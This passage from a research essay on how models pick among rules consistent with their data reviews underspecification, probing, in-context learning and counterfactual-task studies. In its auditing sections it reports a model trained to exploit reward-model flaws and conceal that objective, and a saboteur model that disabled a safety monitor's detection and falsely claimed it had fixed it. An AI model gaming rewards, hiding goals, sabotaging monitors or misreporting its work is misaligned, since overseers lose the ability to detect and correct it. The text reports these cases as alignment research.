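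One shortcut in this task is to assume that a sentence implies another whenever it contains all the other's words. This fails on "the doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, where guessing would score 50%, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that used syntax and those that relied on the shortcut lie in separate basins of the training loss. More training on the same data would therefore probably not move a copy from one group to the other.

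Picking the copy with the best validation score would not solve the problem, and may not even improve accuracy on familiar data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller version of BERT on another language task. The top 15% of runs on the validation set scored only 0.09 percentage points above average on the test set. Validation scores predicted test scores better for the larger version of BERT.

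Models much larger than BERT also vary between runs, as Dubiński and colleagues' inoculated GPT-4.1 models did. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) lists uses of D'Amour and colleagues' 2020 stress tests in medical imaging, language inference and clinical prediction. It also describes a variation by Hinns and colleagues, who look for underspecification by comparing explanations of the predictions made by models from one training pipeline.

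### Checks that need no labels

Most stress tests require someone to know the right answers, but a test of symmetry only involves checking whether two answers agree. If colour should not affect the reward, a developer can recolour each object in any collection and compare the model's predictions before and after. Whenever the two predictions differ, at least one is wrong. If recolouring changes the prediction for 20% of the objects, at least 10% of all the predictions, counting originals and recoloured copies, must be wrong.

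If none of $n$ randomly chosen objects shows a change, the true rate of change among such objects is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. With 3,000 objects, this bound is 0.1%. Unlabelled inputs are usually easy to collect, so a developer can run this test on the inputs the model receives in use. The test is unnecessary if the architecture has the symmetry built in.

Passing the test rules out only one kind of mistake, since a model that predicts a reward for every object also passes. The test also works only if the developer is right that the change should not matter.

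Comparing two copies of a model also requires no labels, but their agreement can be misleading. On familiar sentences, two of the BERT copies disagreed 6.9% of the time on average. At least one copy is wrong whenever two disagree, so the average error rate had to be at least 3.45%, but it was actually about 16%. All 100 copies were marked wrong on 526 of the 9,815 sentences, though McCoy and colleagues thought some of those sentences were mislabeled. Copies trained on the same data share many biases, so they may all miss an unusual rule.

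### Present in the model, or used by it?

A developer can also look inside the model for the concept that the intended rule depends on. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from the model's internal vectors. If it succeeds on new inputs, the vectors contain information about the concept. In an *ablation*, the developer removes a direction or component and measures how the model's output changes, to test whether the model uses what was removed.

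Suppose a network computes a shape score $a$, which is 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and a colour score $b$, which is 1 for red and −1 for blue. If it predicts a reward whenever $b$ is positive, it represents shape without using it. A probe can read the shape perfectly from $a$, but setting $a$ to zero does not change the network's predictions.

Ablation can be misleading too. Suppose a different network predicts a reward whenever $2a+b$ is positive.

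| Object | In training? | $2a+b$ | After setting $a$ to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| Blue circle | Yes | −3 | −1 |
| Blue square | No | 1 | −1 |
| Red circle | No | −1 | 1 |

On the training objects, the ablation changes no predictions, because colour gives the same answer as shape. It reverses the predictions for both new cases, which depend on shape. A developer who tested only the training objects might therefore wrongly conclude that the network does not use shape.

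Real networks can behave like this. When Li and colleagues forced every attention head in their bracket classifiers to spread its attention evenly, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on the badly nested strings often changed a lot. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suspect that the models have backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings but become unreliable on others.

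Each method also has errors of its own. A probe trained only on red squares and blue circles might be reading colour when the developer thinks it is reading shape. A linear probe can miss information that is present, since the small neural networks used by He and colleagues recovered attributes that linear probes could not. An ablation may do damage just by putting the network into a state it never normally reaches. Deleting random directions for comparison, as Belrose and colleagues did, helps guard against this.

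Two different interpretations of a model can both be reproducible. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a translation model whose internal mechanism might represent gender directly or might represent profession as a stand-in for gender. The paper argues that one can decide between these interpretations only by testing their different predictions on out-of-distribution inputs. For this model, one could try sentences about people in professions where their gender is uncommon.

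### Predicting new behaviour from familiar inputs

Li and colleagues tested whether they could predict which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar data by examining its internals only on familiar data. In a properly nested string, read from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. The researchers looked at how each attention head distributed its attention at the end of the string, where the model makes its decision. They called a head hierarchical if its attention separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the other positions, on at least 80% of the familiar strings containing both.

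Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the badly nested strings. The absence of such a head was less informative, because about a third of the models that rejected most of these strings lacked one.

They also made predictions for models they had set aside. The table shows how often each method ranked a random model that followed the nesting rule above a random model that did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The predictor had already seen other models with the same training settings in one test but not in the other.

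| Evidence | Settings seen before | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

When similar models were available for comparison, knowing a model's training settings was more useful than examining its internals. For new settings, that knowledge was almost useless, but the internal evidence still helped. Although the general statistics were unrelated to nesting, they did slightly better than the hierarchical heads in both tests.

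The heads predicted which rule a model followed, but they didn't always help the model follow it. Some heads always attended to positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones so far. Flattening the attention in models with these heads made the models follow the nesting rule less. Other heads attended to those positions only if the whole string ended with too many closing brackets. These heads were just as strongly associated with the nesting rule, but flattening the attention in models with them made the models follow it more. A quarter of these heads also changed their pattern of attention on the unfamiliar strings.

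A second experiment used 79 language models trained to turn English statements into questions. The training sentences fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The rules give different questions for a sentence like "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The presence of an attention head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary predicted the second rule with a score of 0.76, but ablating such heads changed the models' behaviour by less than one percentage point. An internal pattern can therefore reliably indicate which rule a model has learned without being part of the mechanism that applies it.

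To show that a symptom is reliable, however, the researchers needed many models whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs they could measure, and a developer with one large model does not have them. Li and colleagues also warn that individual attention heads probably matter less in larger models, and that useful patterns are harder to find when nobody knows the candidate rules in advance.

### Searching for a hidden objective

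*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could find a model's objective without knowing the candidate objectives. The researchers first had to build a model whose objective they knew. Training on human feedback usually relies on a *reward model*, a separate model that imitates people's ratings. The researchers invented 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They trained a language model on documents that presented these flaws as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

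At least two rules fit this training, a narrow one (exploit these 47 flaws) and a broad one (do whatever reward models rate highly). The model also exploited the other five flaws and new ones described in news articles in its prompt, as one would expect if it had learned the broad rule. The researchers also trained it to conceal the objective when questioned.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been made. Three had access to the model and its training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and failed. The successful teams found the small set of training documents about the flaws, in some cases using a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that splits a model's internal vectors into features that are each active on few inputs. Some teams got the model to reveal information through hostile questioning. The fastest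 team used a sparse autoencoder, but Marks and colleagues found that a simpler search for texts with similar meanings could have achieved the same result.

The teams could succeed largely by finding the message that had taught the model its objective. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the game unrealistically easy. Emergent misalignment, for example, can come from thousands of code samples that never mention harming people, so there would be no such message to find. But the researchers had also trained the model to hide its objective, which may have made the game unrealistically hard.

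Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a similar model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others can test auditing methods on it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* identifies two obstacles to wider use of audits: they take a lot of researchers' time, and it is hard to know whether they have caught everything. Automated agents can reduce the time needed, and they are probably the closest current equivalent of stress tests for large language models.

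In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return empty results and reported that it had fixed the problem. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to examine the results.

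The researcher identified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% and each harmless model one below 50%. The automated agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged the sabotage in individual conversations but lost that evidence when it combined thousands of them. Suppose, for example, that 20 conversations out of 2,000 score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest average 3. The overall average is then 3.07, which is easy to miss. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

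The harmless models in this test behaved worse overall than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. But the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, and some stated their aims openly in their written reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues note that a model that recognizes an audit might behave well only during the audit. The experiment therefore shows that the audit can find open sabotage, even when it is rare, but does not test whether the audit can find concealed sabotage.

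### Writing the rule down

A developer could try to make a model's rule readable from the start, instead of searching for it in the finished model. Paul Christiano proposed a way to do this in 2020, called "Learning the Prior". *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version with an example about dog breeds.

A developer has labelled photographs in which every husky stands on snow, and wants to label new photographs in which some huskies stand on grass. A network might learn that white pixels in the bottom half of the picture mean "husky", because that rule fits the training photographs as well as any description of the dog. People would find this rule absurd, even if they did not know what a husky was. The proposal uses their judgment in place of the network's inductive bias:

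1. People judge how plausible various written instructions $z$ are, and how likely each label would be if the instructions were true. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgment.
2. A machine searches for the instructions that best combine plausibility with fit to the labelled photographs.
3. People use the winning instructions to label some of the new photographs.
4. A network learns from those labels and then handles the rest of the new photographs.

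The search in step 2 maximizes

$$\log P_H(z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P_H(y\mid x,z),$$

where $D$ is the set of labelled photographs and $P_H$ stands for people's judgments. This is Bayesian updating with a human prior. The network in step 4 trains on the same kind of photograph it will have to label, so the move from snow to grass depends on people applying the instructions, and anyone can read those instructions and object to them.

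Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people consider "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" 10,000 times as plausible as the rule about white pixels. If both fit the photographs equally well, the description of the dog scores higher by $\ln 10{,}000\approx 9.2$. Now suppose there are 100 photographs of huskies, and the white-pixel rule gives each correct label a probability of 0.99, while the description gives it 0.90 because some of the dogs are hard to see. The white-pixel rule then gains $100\ln(0.99/0.90)\approx 9.5$, which is enough to put it slightly ahead. A human prior can therefore decide between rules that fit equally well, but enough data can override it when the shortcut fits slightly better. Even then, people would see the absurd rule before using it.

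Here the instructions have to be good enough for people to make correct predictions with them, whereas nothing would force an ordinary model's explanation of its answers to match how it reached them.

Barnes calls the idea more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and most of the difficulties concern $z$. Gradient descent cannot search directly over text, so the machine would need another method, such as imitating how people come up with hypotheses. Much of what a network learns may also be hard to put into words. People usually learn to recognize breeds more easily from examples than from descriptions, and it is unclear what instructions would help someone predict how a protein folds.

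Text that competed with a large network might also be too long to read. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 16 billion bytes. If the text needed one character for each byte, reading it at 250 words a minute would take about 20 years without a break. Barnes suggests that AI systems could help people by breaking the text into smaller questions or debating what it implies, but the check would then depend on those systems being reliable.

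Alternatively, $z$ could be a neural network with written notes on its parts, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People could use the outputs of those parts without understanding every calculation, but the notes might be wrong. For example, a note that calls the snow detector a husky detector fits the training photographs perfectly. People could reject the note if they saw that the detector responded to snow and not to ears, tail or coat. To see that, they would have to understand the network's internal connections, so they would still face the problem of interpreting a model.

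### What the evidence supports for a deployed model

Published checks on the most capable models rely on audits, monitoring, and arguments about how the models were trained. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside guide to the report, describes the argument for this conclusion as more formal than the report's arguments about automated research and chemical and biological weapons.

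Anthropic argues, in part, that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and is still unknown to the company. It gives four grounds for this: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the details of how the current models were trained, and assessments of the finished models. Each ground alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". How much they support together depends on whether they would fail in the same cases. Two checks that each miss a problem 20% of the time will both miss it 4% of the time if their failures are independent, but 20% of the time if they always fail together. A model that recognizes tests could cause several checks to fail together, and Anthropic lists more widespread recognition of tests among the report's limitations.

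METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training had proved effective. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

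A model with limited capability can do less harm, but that is not evidence that it has learned the intended rule. It may have learned an unintended rule and be unable to cause a catastrophe by following it. As models become more capable, there will be less reason to be confident that they won't cause a catastrophe, unless there is better evidence that they have learned the intended rules.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. For its March review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had also used its own measurements of the model and preliminary results from unreleased evaluations. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact parts of it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expected later reviews to have different terms, because Anthropic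 had since announced that it was giving six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees.

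## What happens when the intended rule runs against the model's expectations?

An architecture can enforce an unusual rule as firmly as an expected one, though a mistaken constraint can reduce accuracy, as the control with the wrong rotations suggested. With instructions, documents and examples, the model's existing expectations also influence which rule it follows. Researchers can test how much these expectations matter by keeping the kind of message fixed and varying how unusual the intended rule is.

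### Measuring a preference, then pushing against it

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) studied *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Each prompt contained 16 labelled texts, and either of two features was enough to predict every label. For example, the texts labelled 1 might all be positive film reviews and those labelled 0 negative restaurant reviews. The researchers then tested the model on 1,200 texts where the features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

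The experiments used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3: davinci and text-davinci-002, which was further trained to follow instructions. Both had a strong bias toward sentiment over the other features of a review. Neither had a clear bias toward any feature when the texts were online comments and one of the features was toxicity.

Si and colleagues then tried to shift these preferences in four ways. They added an instruction naming the intended feature, put a short explanation before each label, replaced 1 and 0 with meaningful words such as "short" and "long", or replaced half the examples with ones where the features disagreed. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 labelled reviews by the intended feature instead of sentiment.

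| Intended feature | No change | Instruction | Explanations | Eight deciding examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | 7.6% | 98.9% | 73.6% | 99.3% |
| Contains a certain word | 2.2% | 31.4% | 32.6% | 34.3% |
| Contains a word in capitals | 1.6% | 38.3% | 44.0% | 43.8% |
| Length | 1.4% | 18.9% | 57.4% | 23.9% |
| Final punctuation mark | 0.9% | About 15% | 49.5% | 2.0% |

Meaningful label words raised the rate to 99.5% for film or restaurant and 72.3% for length, but only to 3.4% for punctuation. The model still preferred sentiment to punctuation even with eight examples that contradicted this preference. Explanations appear to have worked better, at 49.5%, but random guessing would also score about 50%, so the model may only have stopped using sentiment.

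The effect of a message also depended on the model. Averaged over all datasets, instructions made text-davinci-002 use the less standard feature 24 percentage points more often, but made davinci use it 2 points less often. Explanations and label words did shift davinci's choices.

### Does a message multiply the odds by a fixed amount?

In the odds calculation, a message multiplies the odds in favour of the intended rule by the same factor, whatever the odds were before, so a message that is enough for an expected rule can be too weak for an unusual one. Treating the percentages in the table as the model's probabilities gives a rough test of this.

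For four of the five features, the instruction multiplied the odds by between 16 and 38. A constant factor of 20 would have produced rates of 15% for punctuation, 22% for length, 25% for capitals and 31% for a certain word, close to the actual rates in three of the four cases. On this reading, the instruction about punctuation was about as strong as most of the others but started from a lower rate. The instruction about films and restaurants was far stronger, multiplying the odds by about 1,100.

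The calculation works less well across datasets. Si and colleagues used almost the same instructions about length and capitals for the online comments, where the model had no strong preference. The rate for length rose from 54.1% to 80.4%, which multiplies the odds by 3.5 instead of 16. For capitals it rose from 51.2% to 56.3%, which multiplies the odds by 1.2 instead of 38. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, an instruction to check for shared words slightly reduced the model's use of that feature.

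Si and colleagues suspect that some features are hard for the model to recognize. If a model cannot reliably tell which words are in capitals, it will make mistakes even when it uses only capitals to choose the label. A starting rate near 50% is also ambiguous, because it could come from a model that uses neither feature. Across the 18 groups of features in the study, the rank correlation between the rates before and after the instruction is about 0.68. Disfavoured rules therefore tended to remain disfavoured, but the initial preference was far from the only factor.

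*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the factor is fixed. In its experiments, models predicted the effects of policies, sometimes with a request to reason step by step. The request multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 17.3 in the baseline cases, but only by 4.8 when the correct answer was counter-intuitive, a 45% smaller benefit in log-odds. This is only indirect evidence about messages that state the right answer, because the request did not.

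### Flipped labels

A cleaner way to vary the rule is to change only what the labels mean. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples of each class with ordinary labels, unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar", or swapped labels, so that positive reviews were marked "negative". If a model follows the swapped examples, its labels for new reviews will be wrong in the ordinary sense of the words.

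When all the example labels were swapped, text-davinci-002's accuracy, scored by the labels' ordinary meanings, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the examples. Small models hardly changed their answers. They also lost much more accuracy than large models when the labels were "foo" and "bar", which suggests that they relied more on the labels' meanings than on the examples.

Instruction training made Google's PaLM models better at learning to use "foo" and "bar" as labels but worse at following swapped labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning models on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored their ability to follow swapped labels, even though none of that training used swapped labels.

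More recent work does not support a strict size threshold. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with little more than a billion parameters could learn swapped labels on some tasks. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, reports that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters never override the meanings of labels. However, the paper's headline measure counts only answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which no answer can do. In its other figures, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the swapped label for about 52% of film reviews after eight swapped examples. Without examples, it had labelled over 90% of them correctly, so the examples had a large effect, but the model still followed the swapped labels only about as often as it would have by guessing.

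More examples can take such a model the rest of the way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave models up to 128 examples and fitted a version of the odds calculation to the results. In their formula, the log-odds that a model follows the unusual rule after $N$ examples are

$$b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}+a\,m.$$

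Here $b$ is the log of the prior odds, $\gamma$ is the weight of the evidence, and $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less. The last term is the effect of a steering vector of strength $m$. Without steering, the model becomes more likely than not to follow the rule after

$$N^*=\left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

examples. Suppose, with made-up values, that $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=\tfrac12$. Prior odds of 99 to 1 against the rule then take about 21 examples to overcome, and odds of 9,800 to 1 take about 84. Doubling the log-odds against a rule quadruples the number of examples needed.

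In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 8B answered yes-or-no questions after seeing example answers from an unlikely character, such as a psychopath. At steering strengths not used to fit the formula, its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's average probabilities. For swapped sentiment labels, the correlation was 0.96, and the model needed many more examples than for the characters.

This is the best evidence that prior odds and examples add up as the calculation assumes. But Bigelow and colleagues estimated $b$ from the same behaviour that the formula describes, and fitted the weight of the evidence separately for each task. The results therefore support the shape of the curve, but do not show that a developer could predict the effect of a new message by separately measuring how unusual the rule is.

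### Familiar tasks under altered conventions

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested whether models could carry out familiar procedures under less familiar conventions, such as addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62. They also checked whether a model had understood the convention by asking an easier question that depended on it. For arithmetic, they asked for the next number, which after 28 in base 9 is 30.

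The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums. The worked examples spelled out each step.

| Base | Direct answer | Step by step | After 16 worked examples | Next-number check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% | 100% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% | 91% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% | 90% |

Only the base changed between instructions. GPT-4 did worst in bases 9 and 11, which are closest to 10 but probably less common in its training text than bases 8 and 16, both widely used in computing. Familiarity therefore seems to have mattered more than similarity to the usual rule. In base 9, GPT-4 passed the check 90% of the time but got fewer than a quarter of the sums right when it answered directly, so misunderstanding the instruction cannot explain most of its mistakes.

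GPT-4 showed the same pattern when it predicted what a program would print. With step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy fell from 73.5% in ordinary Python to 24.8% in a made-up version that numbered list items from 1 instead of 0, though it answered 90.9% of the simpler check questions correctly.

A model can fail an altered task for reasons unrelated to its expectations. For example, the altered task may require a skill that the usual version doesn't. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) examined letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, on which models had done badly. It argues that the models had trouble with counting positions in a list, a known weakness, and not with reasoning by analogy.

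### Where newer models stand

Two-digit sums in base 9 are almost certainly easy for the leading models of 2026. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) gave reasoning models the same kind of problem and prints one correct answer, 66 + 50 = 146 in base 7, which the model checked by converting the numbers to base 10. A single example does not give an error rate, and newer tests use conventions that are harder to work around.

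*Inverse IFEval* (2025) contains 1,012 requests to do things that go against habits from training, such as giving wrong answers on purpose or writing code without comments. On the English questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 73.7, while several strong open models scored below 50. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering tended to do better. One version of Qwen3 scored 54.2 with this reasoning, and its counterpart without it scored 40.3.

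Long reasoning had the opposite effect in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, where Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made small changes to well-known puzzles and contest problems. One puzzle described a pair of rabbits as "permanently infertile", so their number would never change. A reasoning model decided that this must mean temporarily infertile and worked out the usual Fibonacci sequence. Another prompt stated that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and the model treated this as a typo.

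Jang and colleagues used a language model to judge from each response whether the tested model had recognized the changed condition, then measured accuracy among the responses where it had. The table compares puzzle results without and with long reasoning, using either the same model or a close relative.

| Model | Took in the condition, without → with | Correct if it did, without → with |
|---|---|---|
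| Qwen3-32B | 84% → 96% | 74% → 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86% → 97% | 74% → 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 80% → 97% | 66% → 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% → 80% | 80% → 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 94% | 70% → 69% |

In the first three rows, long reasoning made models more likely to notice the unusual condition but less likely to act on it. Cutting off Qwen3-32B's reasoning early raised its score on altered contest problems from 33% to 54%, but lowered its score on the original problems from 75% to 31%.

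The two benchmarks may disagree because *Inverse IFEval* usually builds its questions around an odd request, while Jang and colleagues hide an odd detail in a familiar problem. Longer reasoning gives a model more time to work out the request, but also more opportunities to explain away the detail.

Other results show that models still have some difficulty. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), two models trained by reinforcement learning scored lower on questions with contrary-to-fact rules than on ordinary questions. The 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 75% to 41%, and the 3-billion-parameter model from 64% to 36%. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six leading models to trace the consequences of imaginary changes to the world. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all six were far from perfect. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms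 often determine what would follow.

### Three ways a message can fail

A message can fail because the model doesn't understand it, understands it but doesn't change its behavior, or follows it only when the wording or context resembles training. These failures can look the same in a single test, but a developer can tell them apart by varying the question and the message.

| Test | Not understood | Understood, but not moved | Tied to wording or context |
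|---|---|---|---|
| A simple question that depends on the message | Wrong answer | Right answer | Right answer, at least in familiar wording |
| Deciding inputs, with the message in familiar wording | Expected rule | Expected rule | Intended rule |
| The same inputs, with new wording or a new setting | Expected rule | Expected rule | Often the expected rule |
| The same inputs, with a message of opposite meaning | Little change | Little change | Sometimes the same response as to the original message |

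The last test matters because a model can respond to a message's subject and ignore its meaning, as happened when an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought back the Hitler persona. Before running any of these tests, the developer should check that the model can apply the rule. For the punctuation rule, this means asking the model whether each review ends with an exclamation mark.

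Researchers should also run the whole set of tests for an expected rule and an unusual one, using the same form of message for both. If the model does equally well with both rules on the simple questions but not on the deciding inputs, its expectations are the likely cause. GPT-4's results in bases 8 and 9 come close to this pattern, but they do not fully separate the second failure from the third, because base 8 is both a less surprising rule and a more familiar context than base 9. Researchers could also teach the model two invented conventions, one in many different contexts and the other in only one, and then compare them in a new context.

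Asking a model to recite a message it learned in training is equivalent to asking the simple question. The model that quoted its charter and then chose the cheaper crew passed this check but failed on the deciding inputs. In the vault case, nobody can test whether a reporter is truthful on the deciding inputs, because nobody can reliably label them.

### Does greater capability solve the problem?

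These failures may fade as models get better at working out what people mean, and much of the evidence on messages in a prompt supports this. Large models followed swapped labels that small ones ignored, and Bigelow and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B adopted an unlikely character after a few examples, while the 8B version often needed more. The main exception is the effect of long reasoning on altered puzzles.

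It is less clear that the same holds for what a model learns in training. A model can reread a prompt and reason about it each time it answers. In training, gradient descent changes the parameters in whatever way reduces the loss, and the model later has to act without the message in its context. Understanding the message can influence those changes, as in inoculation prompting, but does not determine them.

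Training can teach an unusual rule when the examples show it. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models had to say whether a series of steps led back to the starting point, answering "no" if it did and "yes" if it didn't. Prompting with examples worked badly, while fine-tuning did much better. But these examples directly contradicted the expected rule. It is harder to convey an unusual rule when no such examples are available.

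The evidence on that problem is thin and not very encouraging. In Meinke and Evans's experiments, statements that conflicted with the examples influenced a much larger GPT-3 model only slightly more than a small one. Training on documents also seems to differ from weighing testimony. Slocum and colleagues found that giving their synthetic documents more credible sources had little effect on whether a model came to believe a false fact, whereas in the odds calculation a more reliable source should be able to overcome longer odds. Stating the fact directly and keeping the documents consistent with each other helped much more.

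If a model follows an unusual rule when prompted, a developer can have it answer inputs that distinguish that rule from the one it would otherwise follow, then train it on those answers without the prompt. Kutasov and colleagues did something similar when they used a system prompt about ethical thinking to generate better responses. Because this method turns the instruction back into examples, it helps most with ambiguities the developer has foreseen.

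A direct test would repeat Si and colleagues' experiment with fine-tuning instead of prompting. Researchers could train models of several sizes on ambiguous examples and measure which of two features each model prefers. They could then train fresh copies on the same examples with a document or instruction naming the other feature, and test the copies without that text. If capability helps with training as it does with prompts, the larger models should shift further towards the named feature, including for the features they initially favoured least.
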